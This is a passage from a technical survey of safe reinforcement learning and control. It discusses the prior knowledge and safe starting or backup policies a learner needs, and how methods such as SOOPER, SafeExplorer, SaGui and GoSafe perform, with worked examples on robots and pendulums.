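A command is safe under both models if $1.2|x| + |u| \le 1$. A nonzero command meets this condition only if $|x| < 5/6$. At $|x| = 5/6$, only the zero command is safe under both models. It takes the robot to the edge without revealing anything about $b$, and at the edge no command is safe under both models. Therefore, if the robot starts at $|x| \ge 5/6$, every algorithm fails with probability at least 1/2 under one of the two models.

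So whether safe learning is possible depends on both the starting state and the uncertainty. An engineer who knows the wiring can start the robot anywhere up to the edge, but one who doesn't has to start it at a distance strictly less than 5/6 from the middle. If the steering might also be disconnected ($b = 0$), the only safe start is the exact middle.

Doing nothing can also remove the chance to learn safely. A robot that starts at 0.5 and doesn't steer moves to 0.6, 0.72 and then 0.864. By then it has not fallen, but it can no longer test the steering safely.

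The common safe policy has to be adaptive in this case, or at least more flexible than the usual linear rule $u = -kx$. That rule needs a $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2 if the wiring is correct, and between −2.2 and −0.2 if it is reversed. Someone who searched only linear controllers would wrongly conclude that safe learning is impossible. The example also shows that knowing a safe policy means knowing something about the model. If the robot is told that $u = -1.2x$ is safe at $x = 0.5$, it can infer that the wiring is correct, because with reversed wiring this command would send it to 1.2.

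For some linear systems, an algorithm can determine whether safe learning is possible. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020) considers a learner that chooses where to start each run. The system must stay in a safety region under all dynamics consistent with the data so far. For runs of one step, a linear-programming algorithm either recovers the true dynamics safely or certifies that no learner could. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses the term *initial uncertainty set* for the dynamics considered possible before any data are collected.

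Suppose the next state is $x' = ax$, where $a$ is unknown but between −3 and 3, and $x$ has to stay between −1 and 1. A start at 0.3 is safe because the next state is at most 0.9 from zero, and observing that state reveals $a$. But if $x$ has to stay between 1 and 2 and $a$ is between 0.4 and 1.1, no start is safe. Even from 2, the next state could be 0.8. Nobody supplies a policy in this framework, but someone has to place the system at the chosen starting point for each run.

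### Initial information in linear-quadratic control

The *linear-quadratic regulator* is a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a cost that grows with the square of the distance from a target and the square of the control effort. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a one-dimensional version,

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,$$

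where the learner doesn't know $a$ and $b$, and $w_t$ is random noise. At every step, the expected next position $ax_t + bu_t$ must lie between two limits, $D_L < 0$ and $D_U > 0$.

They argue that prior knowledge is necessary because no first action is safe for all values of $a$ and $b$. In their set-up, this becomes true only at the second step. The system starts at zero, where the command $u = 0$ gives an expected position of zero whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The noise then moves the system away from zero without revealing anything about $a$ or $b$. For any command the learner chooses next, some value of $a$ is large enough to push the expected position past a limit. Their conclusion therefore holds, but it depends on the noise.

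Schiffer and Janson call a set of dynamics *feasible* if one adaptive controller is safe with high probability for every member, which is the condition proved above. They note that feasibility is necessary, and then make two slightly stronger assumptions. The first is that $a$ and $b$ lie in known intervals of positive numbers, so the learner already knows the sign of $b$. The second is that the learner has a controller $C^{\text{init}}$ that satisfies

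$$D_L + \frac{b}{\log T} \le a x + b\,C^{\text{init}}(x) \le D_U - \frac{b}{\log T}$$

at every position $x$ that it is likely to encounter in $T$ steps. The gap of $b/\log T$ leaves room for small random variations in the commands, which the learner uses to estimate $a$ and $b$. Apart from this gap, they argue, the assumption only says that the learner can identify some safe controller, and without one safe learning is clearly impossible.

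They also show how narrow intervals provide such a controller when the noise is at most $\bar w$. An engineer can pick any $a_0$ and $b_0$ from the intervals and use $u = -(a_0/b_0)x$, which would bring the expected position to zero if the guess were exactly right. This controller satisfies the second assumption if neither interval is wider than

$$\frac{\min(D_U,|D_L|) - \bar b/\log T}{(1 + \bar a/\underline b)\,(D_{\max} + \bar w)}.$$

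Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the upper ends of the intervals, $\underline b$ is the lower end for $b$, and $D_{\max}$ is the larger of $D_U$ and $|D_L|$. Suppose the limits are ±1, the noise is at most 0.5, $a$ is between 1.1 and 1.3, $b$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the run lasts a million steps. The formula gives a maximum width of about 0.25, and both intervals are 0.2 wide. The engineer can therefore rely on $u = -1.2x$ without testing it.

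Schiffer and Janson call the two kinds of assumption equivalent when the noise is bounded, but this calculation only shows how to get a controller from narrow intervals. A separate argument shows how to get narrow intervals from a controller. If the learner runs the safe controller with small variations for $(\log T)^{10}$ steps, it can estimate $a$ and $b$ to within $1/\log T$, so it doesn't need to know in advance that they lie well away from zero. However, this phase is shorter than the run only if the run exceeds about $3 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

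With this initial information, safety need not slow learning much. If the noise is sometimes large enough to carry the system from one limit to the other, Schiffer and Janson's learner has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, also the best possible rate without safety limits. For other noise without heavy tails, they prove a rate of $T^{2/3}$.

### Replacing the policy with fast reactions

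Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, claim zero violation without a stabilising initial policy, even though part of the dynamics is completely unknown. Their system runs in continuous time:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

$\dot x$ is the velocity of the state, $f$ describes how the state drifts without commands, and $g$ describes the effect of the commands. The only information the controller has about $f$ is that it is continuous and stays finite within the safe set.

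They first prove that safety is impossible if the system starts on the boundary of the safe set and the controller has observed only its current state. Whatever command the controller chooses, some drift $f$ is strong enough to push the system out, even if the controller knows $g$ exactly.

An arbitrarily short history is enough to change this. Just before each decision, the controller measures the velocity $\dot x^-$ produced by its last command $u_{\text{last}}$. Since $f$ and $g$ can't change in an instant, a new command $u$ produces the velocity

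$$\dot x^- + g(x)(u - u_{\text{last}}).$$

The formula no longer contains the unknown drift. In one of their simulations, $\dot x = 1.5x + u$, the limits are ±0.2 and the system starts at 0.1999. Under the original controller, $u = -x$, it moves outward at a speed of about 0.1. Suppose the new controller uses only the fact that one unit of command changes the velocity by between 0.5 and 2 units, and not the drift coefficient of 1.5. Lowering the command by 0.3 then reduces the velocity by between 0.15 and 0.6, which is enough to turn the system inward.

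If the wiring were reversed, the same correction would push the system out of the safe set faster. Ray and colleagues therefore assume that the engineers know the directions in which the commands push the state, including their signs, and the strength of each push to within fixed factors. They argue that this is often known from mechanics. For example, turning the handlebars left makes a bicycle turn left. The controller also needs a *barrier function*, which is positive exactly at the safe states and so shows which way is inward. The method also requires that the system start inside the safe set, that there be no noise, and that the commands can be as large as necessary.

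These assumptions imply a safe policy, although none is given explicitly. The correction rule is safe for every permitted $f$, so it is the common safe policy that the general argument requires.

The theorem also requires a controller that can immediately push the state in any direction, which excludes many machines. This takes at least as many independent commands as there are state variables. A car's state includes its position and speed, but braking immediately changes only the speed. In the earlier example, at 20 m/s and 39 metres from the obstacle, the measured velocity would not help. Ray and colleagues' vehicle examples aren't covered by the theorem either, because they have one steering command for two or four state variables. They report zero violations in the four-variable simulation, but with their printed settings the vehicle starts far outside the safe set, which makes that result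 hard to interpret.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit of continuous measurement. If a robot is one centimetre from the edge and measures its position every hundredth of a second, a drift towards the edge faster than 1 m/s takes it over before the next measurement. If the drift is completely unknown, no fixed interval is short enough. Engineers would need to know how fast the state can change and keep the robot far enough from the edge to allow for it. Ray and colleagues leave discrete-time systems and noise to future work.

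Continuous measurement can even compensate for not knowing the sign of a command's effect, called the control direction. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that this was an obstacle to stabilising systems for many years, until Nussbaum found a form of feedback that overcame it. *Funnel control* (2023) explains that the controller multiplies the feedback by a function such as $k^2\cos k$, whose sign keeps changing and whose swings get larger as $k$ grows, so the controller tries both directions. *Proxy Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a function of this type in a simulation where the effect of the command and other parameters are unknown. An angle has to stay within 20 degrees, and it does, although its reference signal swings to 30.

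This is consistent with the limit of 5/6 in the embankment example, because that limit depends on the length of a time step. If the robot can observe and steer ten times as often, its distance from the middle grows by only 1.8% between commands, and the limit rises from 0.833 to 0.982. In continuous time the limit becomes 1, so any start strictly inside the edge is enough. But the controller then has to react instantly, and its commands may have to be very large.

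### Replacing it with a margin or a rough model

Another possible replacement is a safety margin at the start. *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) considers two unknown parameters, $\mu$ and $\nu$, with upper limits $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$. The controller begins with estimates $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\nu_0$ and revises both at a rate set by $\gamma$. The theorem requires the barrier function $h$ at the starting state to satisfy

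$$h(x_0) \ge \frac{\hat\mu_0^2 + \bar\mu^2}{2\gamma} + \frac{\hat\nu_0^2 + \bar\nu^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The proof subtracts a penalty for estimation errors from $h$, and the condition keeps the remainder from being negative at the start. Suppose $h(x) = 1 - x^2$, both upper limits are 2, both initial estimates are 1, and $\gamma = 10$. The right-hand side is 0.5, so the system has to start within 0.71 of $x = 0$. Raising $\gamma$ to 100 widens this to 0.97. Faster adaptation, like faster measurement, reduces the margin needed. The control law also divides by a lower limit on the effect of the commands, so the designers have to know that limit, and with it the direction in which the commands act.

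In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) start from a rough model that lists the possible next states for every state and action, always including the true one. From this model they calculate where the learner can act safely. This *feasible zone* is the largest set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state also has an action in the set. The learner explores the zone, removes from the model the next states that its data rule out, and computes a larger zone. It stops when neither the zone nor the model changes any more.

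In experiments on classic control tasks, this took only a few rounds and caused no violations. The method doesn't need an initial policy, but it needs an upper limit on how fast the dynamics can vary between states and actions. It also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that a run can start in any state.

The feasible zone can be much smaller than the set of states from which an adaptive policy is safe. On the embankment, it contains only the exact middle with a steering command of zero. From anywhere else, one of the two wirings takes the robot at least 20% farther out, so no larger set satisfies the definition. A learner confined to this zone would stay in the middle and never discover the wiring, although a single test at 0.5 would reveal it safely. The zone is smaller because its definition requires a way to stay safe without using anything learned during the run, whereas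 the adaptive policy uses what it learns from its first command.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possible next state outside it. They conclude that the dynamics must be continuous in some way. Continuity allows data from inside the zone to inform predictions outside it, but other kinds of knowledge can do this too. On the embankment, the robot knows that $b$ is the same everywhere, so one test determines the wiring for every position. Roderick and colleagues' analogies between distant states have the same effect. Without any such knowledge, each untried action would be harmful under some plausible model, and a learner that had to avoid all violations could never leave its starting policy, however safe that policy was.

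## Where safe starting policies come from and how well they hold up

If a learner needs prior knowledge, it matters how hard that knowledge is to get. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that research on safe learning often leaves out how to compute the initial policy and what makes it effective. The engineers on the building site could stop the robot, reuse an old program, or train a policy in a simulator. These options take very different amounts of effort, and each leaves something unproved.

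### Stopping, old programs and linear controllers

Stopping is the easiest option to set up because it needs no training. It works if the robot can brake in time and does no harm while parked, which may not be true on a road that trucks use. Some machines can't safely stop. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) tested their method on a simulated drone and a simulated pole balanced on a cart because both fail if they receive no commands.

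An existing program or an experienced driver comes with a record. Suppose the site's old delivery program has driven for five years without a fall. That is good evidence about the same route with the same loads, but weak evidence about heavier loads or a wetter season. The record can also make the program look safer than it is. If a foreman stopped the robot whenever it looked unsteady, he may have prevented some falls, and the learner gets the program without the foreman. A human teacher's demonstrations have a similar weakness, since a good driver seldom skids and therefore seldom shows how to get out of a skid.

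For a machine that has to balance, engineers often start with a linear controller designed for a linear approximation of the dynamics near the balance point. If this controller stabilises the approximation, a classical result in control theory guarantees that it also stabilises the real machine from some region around the balance point. The result does not give the size of that region, but a backup controller needs a region of known size, like the invariant set that Koller and colleagues assume.

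The size depends on details such as the strength of the motor. Let $\theta$ be the angle of an upright pendulum about a metre long, and suppose its motor can supply an angular acceleration $u$ of at most 2 rad/s² in either direction. Near the top,

$$\ddot\theta = 10\,\theta + u.$$

In this approximation, no controller of any kind can bring the pendulum back unless

$$\left|\theta + \frac{\dot\theta}{\sqrt{10}}\right| < \frac{2}{10}.$$

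The controller can recover a pendulum at rest that leans by up to 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. If the pendulum is already falling outward at 0.5 rad/s, the limit is only 2.4 degrees. If the motor is a quarter weaker than its data sheet specifies, the right-hand side drops to 0.15, and the controller can't recover a pendulum that passes through the vertical at 0.5 rad/s. A linear controller is easy to design, but engineers who want to use it as a backup have to know the machine well enough to determine where the controller stops working.

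### A simulator with a bounded error

To carry a policy's safety over from a simulator to the real machine, engineers need a limit on how wrong the simulator can be. Wendl and colleagues write the plausible dynamics as

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{\, f : |f(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)| \le u(s,a)\ \text{for all } s, a \,\},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the simulator's prediction and $u$ is now the largest possible error. A policy that meets the budget for every $f$ in this set also meets it in reality. But someone has to supply $u$ for every state and action, including those where nobody has measured anything. An error bound from dry concrete is worthless on wet clay.

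In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues used a more practical method to make the prior policies cautious. They trained each policy in many versions of the simulator with randomly varied physics, such as a longer pole or a weaker motor, and added a penalty to the cost wherever the versions predicted different next states. This prepares the policy for simulator errors in the physical properties that the engineers thought to vary.

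SOOPER then continued learning under different dynamics from those of the training simulator. The five tasks involved a small robot that steers among hazards, a race car, a cart that swings up a pole, a walking humanoid and a two-legged walker. In the race-car task, the training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground that the test version included. The three competing methods, which started from the same prior policies, were SAILR and two standard solvers for constrained MDPs that guarantee safety only at the end of training.

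Wendl and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and recorded the highest cost during training. They estimated costs by averaging over batches of 128 runs. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, it also earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. A version given only camera images of the cart and pole was also safe.

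SOOPER also met its constraints when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1, even though its priors were trained in simulators without such noise. In another test, three priors with different degrees of caution all led to safe learning and similar final performance. But all three were cautious enough for the gap between their training and the test conditions, so the test doesn't show how badly things go when a prior isn't cautious enough.

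The strongest evidence comes from a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays in both its motors and the cameras that tracked it. Its prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five repetitions of the whole experiment, SOOPER kept the average cost within the constraint throughout training and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward.

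A run can stay within the constraint and still include some collisions. Hitting a tyre counts toward the constraint in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds little and a crash at 2 m/s adds four times as much as one at 1 m/s. The published curves show the mean over the five repetitions, which could hide a single run that exceeded the limit. Still, a prior from an imperfect simulator was good enough for a real car with real delays.

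### Recorded data

Engineers who lack a good simulator may be able to train a prior policy from recordings instead. Wendl and colleagues also trained one using only 2 million recorded transitions of the simulated robot among hazards. Their method learns a model from the recordings and penalises actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, which keeps the policy close to what the data cover. Starting from this prior, SOOPER again stayed within its budget and collected more reward than the other methods.

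They repeated this on the real race car with only 25,000 transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on the prior without breaking the constraint. But the car collected those transitions while driving under the policy from the simulator, so the researchers already had a reasonably safe policy before they recorded any data.

This is a general problem with recorded data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning from recordings causes no additional falls but depends on a dataset whose collection involved failures of its own. The dataset's coverage also limits which policies the learner can find. A cautious method trained on careful driving sensibly keeps the robot away from the edge of the building site, but it doesn't produce a backup that can rescue a robot already there.

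### Practising where mistakes are allowed

Yang and colleagues propose training a policy for safety alone, in a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. Their method, SaGui, calls this policy the guide. The guide is trained without information about the later task. It is rewarded for moving far from its current state, which makes it explore, and must keep its expected cost within a limit. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. The guide collects the first data, and training pushes the student to imitate the guide more strongly when the student is unsafe and less strongly once it is safe.

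The guide's safety carries over under one condition. Let $\Xi$ be the map that turns a state of the real task into a state of the practice task by leaving out some information. If the map merges two real states, they must have the same expected future cost:

$$\Xi(s_1) = \Xi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^c_\pi(s_1,a) = Q^c_\pi(s_2,a)\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } \pi.$$

The practice site can therefore leave out the delivery address, which makes no difference to whether the robot falls, but it must include how wet the clay is. Under this condition, any policy that is safe at the practice site is also safe in the real task, but the condition in effect assumes there is no gap between simulator and reality. The engineers can leave some room for error by setting a stricter cost limit during practice than in the real task. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SaGui prevented violations "almost completely".

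Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues study what goes wrong in the remaining cases. They observe that a machine's dynamics are often the same everywhere. A drone that can steady itself in one corner of a room can do so in the others, so a policy trained only to stay safe can protect a learner that explores the whole room. They train this safety policy in simulation, where they can start it from any state, including states close to failure. They then freeze it and train a second policy to fly to randomly chosen goals.

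The safety policy also learns to predict how many steps it would need to return to a calm state and how close it would come to a limit on the way. It predicts a range of outcomes, and the switching rule uses the average of the worst tenth. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when it would need more than 70 steps to reach a calm state, and it returns control only when the learner's proposed action would leave it needing fewer than 30 steps.

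During exploration, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and the drone at most 7 in a million. Some runs had none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes, but on the cart it reached about 98% of its goals, compared with 70% for the protected learner. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues did not try to prove a guarantee because they thought it would require strong assumptions about the dynamics and a nearly perfect safety policy.

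For the cart, the number of mistakes varied widely between safety policies that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers trained four of these policies for 2 million steps each and ran three learners with each policy. One policy allowed no mistakes with any of its learners, while the worst allowed more than 25. Every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so it had taken over too late. In a typical failure, the networks that predict the outcome disagreed strongly just beforehand, which suggests that those states were rare in pretraining.

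The switching rule may have contributed to the mistakes. While the learner is in control, the rule assesses the current state as if the safety policy will act next, and it doesn't check the learner's own action. The car that braked at 39 metres instead of 41 failed for the same reason. Lowering the takeover threshold to 30 steps eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached few of its goals.

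Both phases used the same simulated machines, so a gap between simulator and reality cannot explain the mistakes. The four safety policies made anywhere from no mistakes to dozens, depending on chance during training. Someone who had trained only the best one would have concluded that the method was perfectly safe.

### Learning the backup along with the task

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) skips the separate practice phase and trains the backup while the learner works on its task. The backup learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. The rule can depend on history. For instance, the robot might be allowed to enter the area under a crane only after it has signalled to the operator. RECREG adds to the state a small memory of which parts of the rule the robot has already fulfilled, so the backup can treat the rule as an ordinary set of forbidden states.

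As with Goodall's shield, the learner may act only if the backup's risk of failing afterwards is below a limit for that step, and the limits add up to no more than the risk permitted for the whole run. The safety theorem assumes that the system starts in states where the backup is safe enough, and that the program can correctly compute the backup's failure probability.

How much of this the learner can satisfy at the start of training depends on what it knows, and Goodall and Belardinelli distinguish three modes. If the transition probabilities are fully known, RECREG guarantees safety from the beginning of training, because the learner can work out a backup before acting. If the learner has to estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantees are statistical and depend on having enough data. In the third mode, the learner estimates the risk directly without a model, and the guarantee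 is that its estimates eventually converge.

Only the first mode provides a safe start, because it assumes complete knowledge of the dynamics. In the other two, the backup policy has barely learned anything at first, and the risk estimates protecting it are no better. Training the backup while learning the task can save effort and improve the backup in the states that matter, but a safe start still requires prior knowledge.

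### When a poor backup is worse than none

Daneshmand and colleagues, who propose a method called SafeExplorer, give the most complete account of the drawbacks of using a backup. In their method, a recovery policy takes over when a walking robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture, and steers it back. The region starts small and grows during training. The learner updates its policy from the steps it controlled itself, and also imitates the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

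Daneshmand and colleagues compared this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three simulated robots. They averaged the falls over ten runs and also counted those that happened while the recovery policy was learning.

| Robot | Falls with plain PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction with both counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21-fold |
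| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8-fold |

Without the pretraining falls, the reductions would be about 255-fold, 43-fold and 21-fold. For the Ant, a four-legged robot, training the recovery policy alone caused nearly half as many falls as plain PPO. This can still be worthwhile if the early falls happen in a simulator or on a padded test rig. Sharing one recovery policy among several learners also means fewer pretraining falls per run. With 40 runs, the reductions rise to 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold.

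The Ant's recovery policy was the weakest of the three, and about 9% of its interventions ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to its training reward, which penalised the strong commands that balancing in three dimensions sometimes needs. For comparison, they adapted two earlier methods to use the same recovery policy. With these methods, the Ant fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, considerably more often than with PPO and no recovery policy.

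A fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, shows how severe this problem can be. It falls quickly, about once every 210 steps under plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues changed only the recovery policy. The policy's *catch rate* is the share of falling robots that it saves in a separate test.

| Recovery policy | Falls in 8 million steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (plain PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
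| Catch rate 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Catch rate 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy reduced falls to about a quarter, but also reduced the reward by a quarter. With the other two, falls roughly tripled and the learner hardly learned to walk. A rough calculation helps explain the difference. If every takeover carried the risk measured in the test, the robot would fall about once every 33 takeovers with a 97% catch rate, but more than once every four with a 72% catch rate. The recovery policy takes over every time the robot leaves a small region, which an untrained walker does constantly. If the recovery policy keeps failing, the runs end before the learner gets much practice at walking.

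The catch rate, which is how often a recovery policy brings the robot back into the safe region, can be measured before any task training begins. Daneshmand and colleagues let a walker move without help and saved its state whenever it first crossed the boundary where the recovery policy would take over. They collected 200 of these states for each boundary they tested. Without recovery, 88 to 97% of the walkers fell within about 15 to 20 steps. They then started the recovery policy from each saved state and counted how often it succeeded. The catch rate predicted which recovery policies would help, but the reward the policies earned in their own training did not.

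With only three recovery policies, the experiment can't show where between 72% and 97% the benefit begins, and the threshold probably differs between robots. The experiment also tests only one part of the system. With an earlier version of the switching rule, the walker still fell 33,000 to 35,500 times, even with the recovery policy that caught 97%. That rule measured the robot's distance from its normal posture, which never exceeded about 0.55 when the walker collapsed. Once the permitted distance grew past that value, the robot could fall to the ground without triggering the takeover. In the experiments with this rule, 61% of the falls happened in runs where the recovery policy never acted. All these results come from simulation, and Daneshmand and colleagues say that fewer simulated falls don't guarantee safety on a real robot.

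### What testing can show

Since none of these sources comes with a full proof for a real machine, engineers will want to test the policy they have. If a backup fails with probability $p$ in each trial, it survives $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. A run of $n$ successes therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate above

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

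After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If one trial fails, the engineers need about 470 trials in total to support the same bound. The 97% catch rate is a rough estimate, because six misses among 200 states are compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 6%.

A failure rate of 1% may also be far too high. In one HalfCheetah run with SafeExplorer, the robot used its recovery policy 80,546 times, so that rate would have allowed about 800 falls. With a permitted risk of 5% over 1,000 steps, RECREG requires a risk below 0.00005 at each step. Confirming this by testing alone would take about 60,000 trials without a failure, and each failure would destroy a robot if the trials used real ones at the edge of a drop.

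Testing a baseline policy for a constrained MDP raises a similar difficulty, because the engineers have to estimate an average cost. Suppose a run can cost anything from 0 to 100 units. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 128 runs the engineers can be 95% confident that the expected cost is no more than about 11 units above the average they measured. If a policy averaged 10 units in the test, they can be that confident that it meets a budget of 21, but not a budget of 15. The inequality assumes nothing about how the costs are distributed within their range, so engineers who know more about the distribution may be able to get a tighter bound.

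These calculations also assume that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, which a learner tends to change. Suppose the backup works on dry ground but fails half the time on wet clay, and each test has a one in a thousand chance of taking place on wet clay. The backup then has an 86% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the learner finds a shortcut across the clay, so that a tenth of all takeovers happen there, the backup fails in 5% of takeovers.

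Daneshmand and colleagues measured a shift of this kind on the Ant. They took the states in which two learners had called on the same recovery policy and replayed the recoveries. The policy saved the robot 91% of the time for SafeExplorer, but 70% of the time for a version that didn't imitate successful recoveries. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the recovery policy was identical, so its failure rate more than tripled just because a different learner was handing over control. A backup's test result therefore depends on the learner that uses it, and engineers should repeat the test with new states as the learner changes.

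Choosing among several candidates also weakens the evidence. If engineers train ten backups that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 300 of its tests is about 40%. Since Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found large differences between safety policies trained in the same way, picking the best one is often sensible, but the engineers then have to test it again on trials they didn't use to choose it.

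The engineers can reduce the problem of changing conditions through design. They could divide the robot's speeds into ten bands, test the braking routine separately in each, and forbid any speed outside them. About 530 successful trials per band, or 5,300 in all, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every band at once. The result holds however the learner divides its time between the bands, provided that the ground and loads within each band are like those in the tests.

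## Whether a safe starting point is enough to reach good performance

A reliable backup keeps the robot from falling but doesn't determine how many loads the robot delivers. Several of the methods described so far guarantee only the best behavior the learner can reach from its starting point, which can be much worse than the best safe behavior.

### Safe speeds on both sides of a gap

Suppose the robot has to cross a track with regular ridges. Between 1.5 and 2 m/s, the ridges shake it so hard that its load falls off. At lower speeds it rolls gently over each ridge, and at higher speeds its wheels skim the tops. The engineers know only that 1.0 m/s is safe. SafeOpt would raise the speed step by step, stop just short of 1.5 m/s and never test 2.5 m/s, which is also safe. If the robot delivers 28 loads per shift at 1.4 m/s and could deliver 50 at 2.5 m/s, it delivers 22 fewer loads per shift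 than it could.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) write in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* that a learner generally can't find the best safe setting without trying an unsafe one, so they aim for the best setting reachable from the initial safe settings. Gaps between safe regions are also common enough to matter in practice. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that even linear systems can have several separate regions of safe controller settings.

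### A larger and better-placed seed

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* sets a harder standard by comparing its learner with the best action that is safe by a small margin $\epsilon$, even if unsafe actions separate it from the starting set. Meeting this standard requires more prior knowledge of the safety function's form and a starting set where sampling can reveal the rest of the function.

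On the ridged track, suppose the engineers know that the robot's stability is a quadratic function of its speed $v$, but not which one. The true function is

$$g(v) = v^2 - 3.5v + 3,$$

which is negative only between 1.5 and 2 m/s. A quadratic has three coefficients, so exact readings at three speeds determine it everywhere. If the seed contains 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 m/s, the robot can calculate that $g(2.5) = 0.5$ and switch straight to 2.5 m/s. With only two speeds in the seed, infinitely many quadratics fit the readings, and some of them are negative at 2.5 m/s.

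Seed placement matters because readings contain errors. If each reading is accurate to within 0.005, the prediction at 2.5 m/s is off by at most 0.16, which is small enough to certify that speed. If the seed speeds are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 m/s instead, the same errors can shift the prediction by almost 1.7, more than three times the true value.

The paper's algorithm, SGP-UCB, first chooses actions at random from the seed. It then repeatedly picks the action that could have the highest reward among those it has certified as safe. The required length of the first phase is inversely proportional to a number that measures how well the seed covers the ways the safety function can vary. If the seed leaves one of these undetermined, the number is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Otherwise, for standard kernels, the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even when measured against the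 best action across the gap.

The theorem requires a very large seed for the smooth functions that engineers often model with a Gaussian process. The seed's size grows like $(d + \log(T/\epsilon))^d$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable settings and $T$ the number of rounds. The paper's simulations used two settings, 500 rounds and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Ignoring constants, this gives a seed of about 160 actions, more than the 100 actions on the whole list.

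In the simulations, SGP-UCB's performance depended heavily on the seed's size. With a large seed, it had lower regret than SafeOpt and a related method, neither of which could reach the best action. With a medium seed, the related method did better on average. With a small seed, SGP-UCB performed poorly because it couldn't extend its safe set far enough.

### Crossing the gap with a backup ready

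Baumann and colleagues cross gaps without knowing the form of the safety function. Their algorithm, GoSafe, uses the fact that a robot's run takes time, so a monitoring program can interrupt it before anything breaks. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it has nothing left to gain in the first safe region.
2. It varies the starting state as well and learns which settings keep the machine safe from which states. This gives it a map of backup controllers.
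3. It tries settings from anywhere on the list, including ones that may be unsafe. If the machine reaches the border of the mapped states, GoSafe switches to a setting that it knows to be safe from there.

If a run in the third stage finishes without interruption, GoSafe adds the new setting to the safe set and explores the region around it in the same way. It marks settings whose runs were interrupted and retries them if the map later grows enough.

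With probability at least $1-\delta$, no run violates a constraint. GoSafe also finds a setting within $\epsilon$ of the best safe one, if a run with the best setting never touches the border of the largest region that GoSafe can map. On the ridged track, for example, the robot has to accelerate through the dangerous speeds to reach 2.5 m/s. GoSafe discovers the fast region if the load sways only a little on the way. But if the load sways so much that the slow setting might not steady it, GoSafe stops every attempt, even when the load would have stayed on. The theorem also assumes known Lipschitz constants and continuous monitoring of the state.

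Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum that had to stay upright, tuning two controller gains. After 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 trials of mapping, GoSafe began its wider search. Most trials in that search ended early, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first. The pendulum never fell in any of the runs. A standard method that tolerates failures found a similar controller much sooner, after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided the failures but needed more than 100 additional trials for a small gain in performance.

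### When safe data reveal nothing new

A monitoring program does not help if a bad action causes harm immediately. In that case, the learner has to certify that each new action is safe before trying it, using only data from actions already known to be safe.

Suppose the robot tilts by an unknown $f$ degrees for each kilogram it carries, and it falls over if it tilts by more than 10 degrees. If the engineers know only that it can drive safely when empty, they can run it that way for years without learning anything about $f$, because an empty robot doesn't tilt, whatever $f$ is. If they know that it can safely carry up to 5 kg, they may need only one trip to find a much higher safe load. A tilt of 2.5 degrees with 5 kg, measured to within 0.1 degrees, means that $f$ is at most 0.52, so the robot can safely carry 19 kg.

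Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, turn this problem into a general lower bound. Let $P$ be a set of safe actions with two properties:

- Even exact knowledge of the constraint on $P$ would not certify any action outside it. For every such action, some constraint function agrees with everything known and makes the action unsafe.
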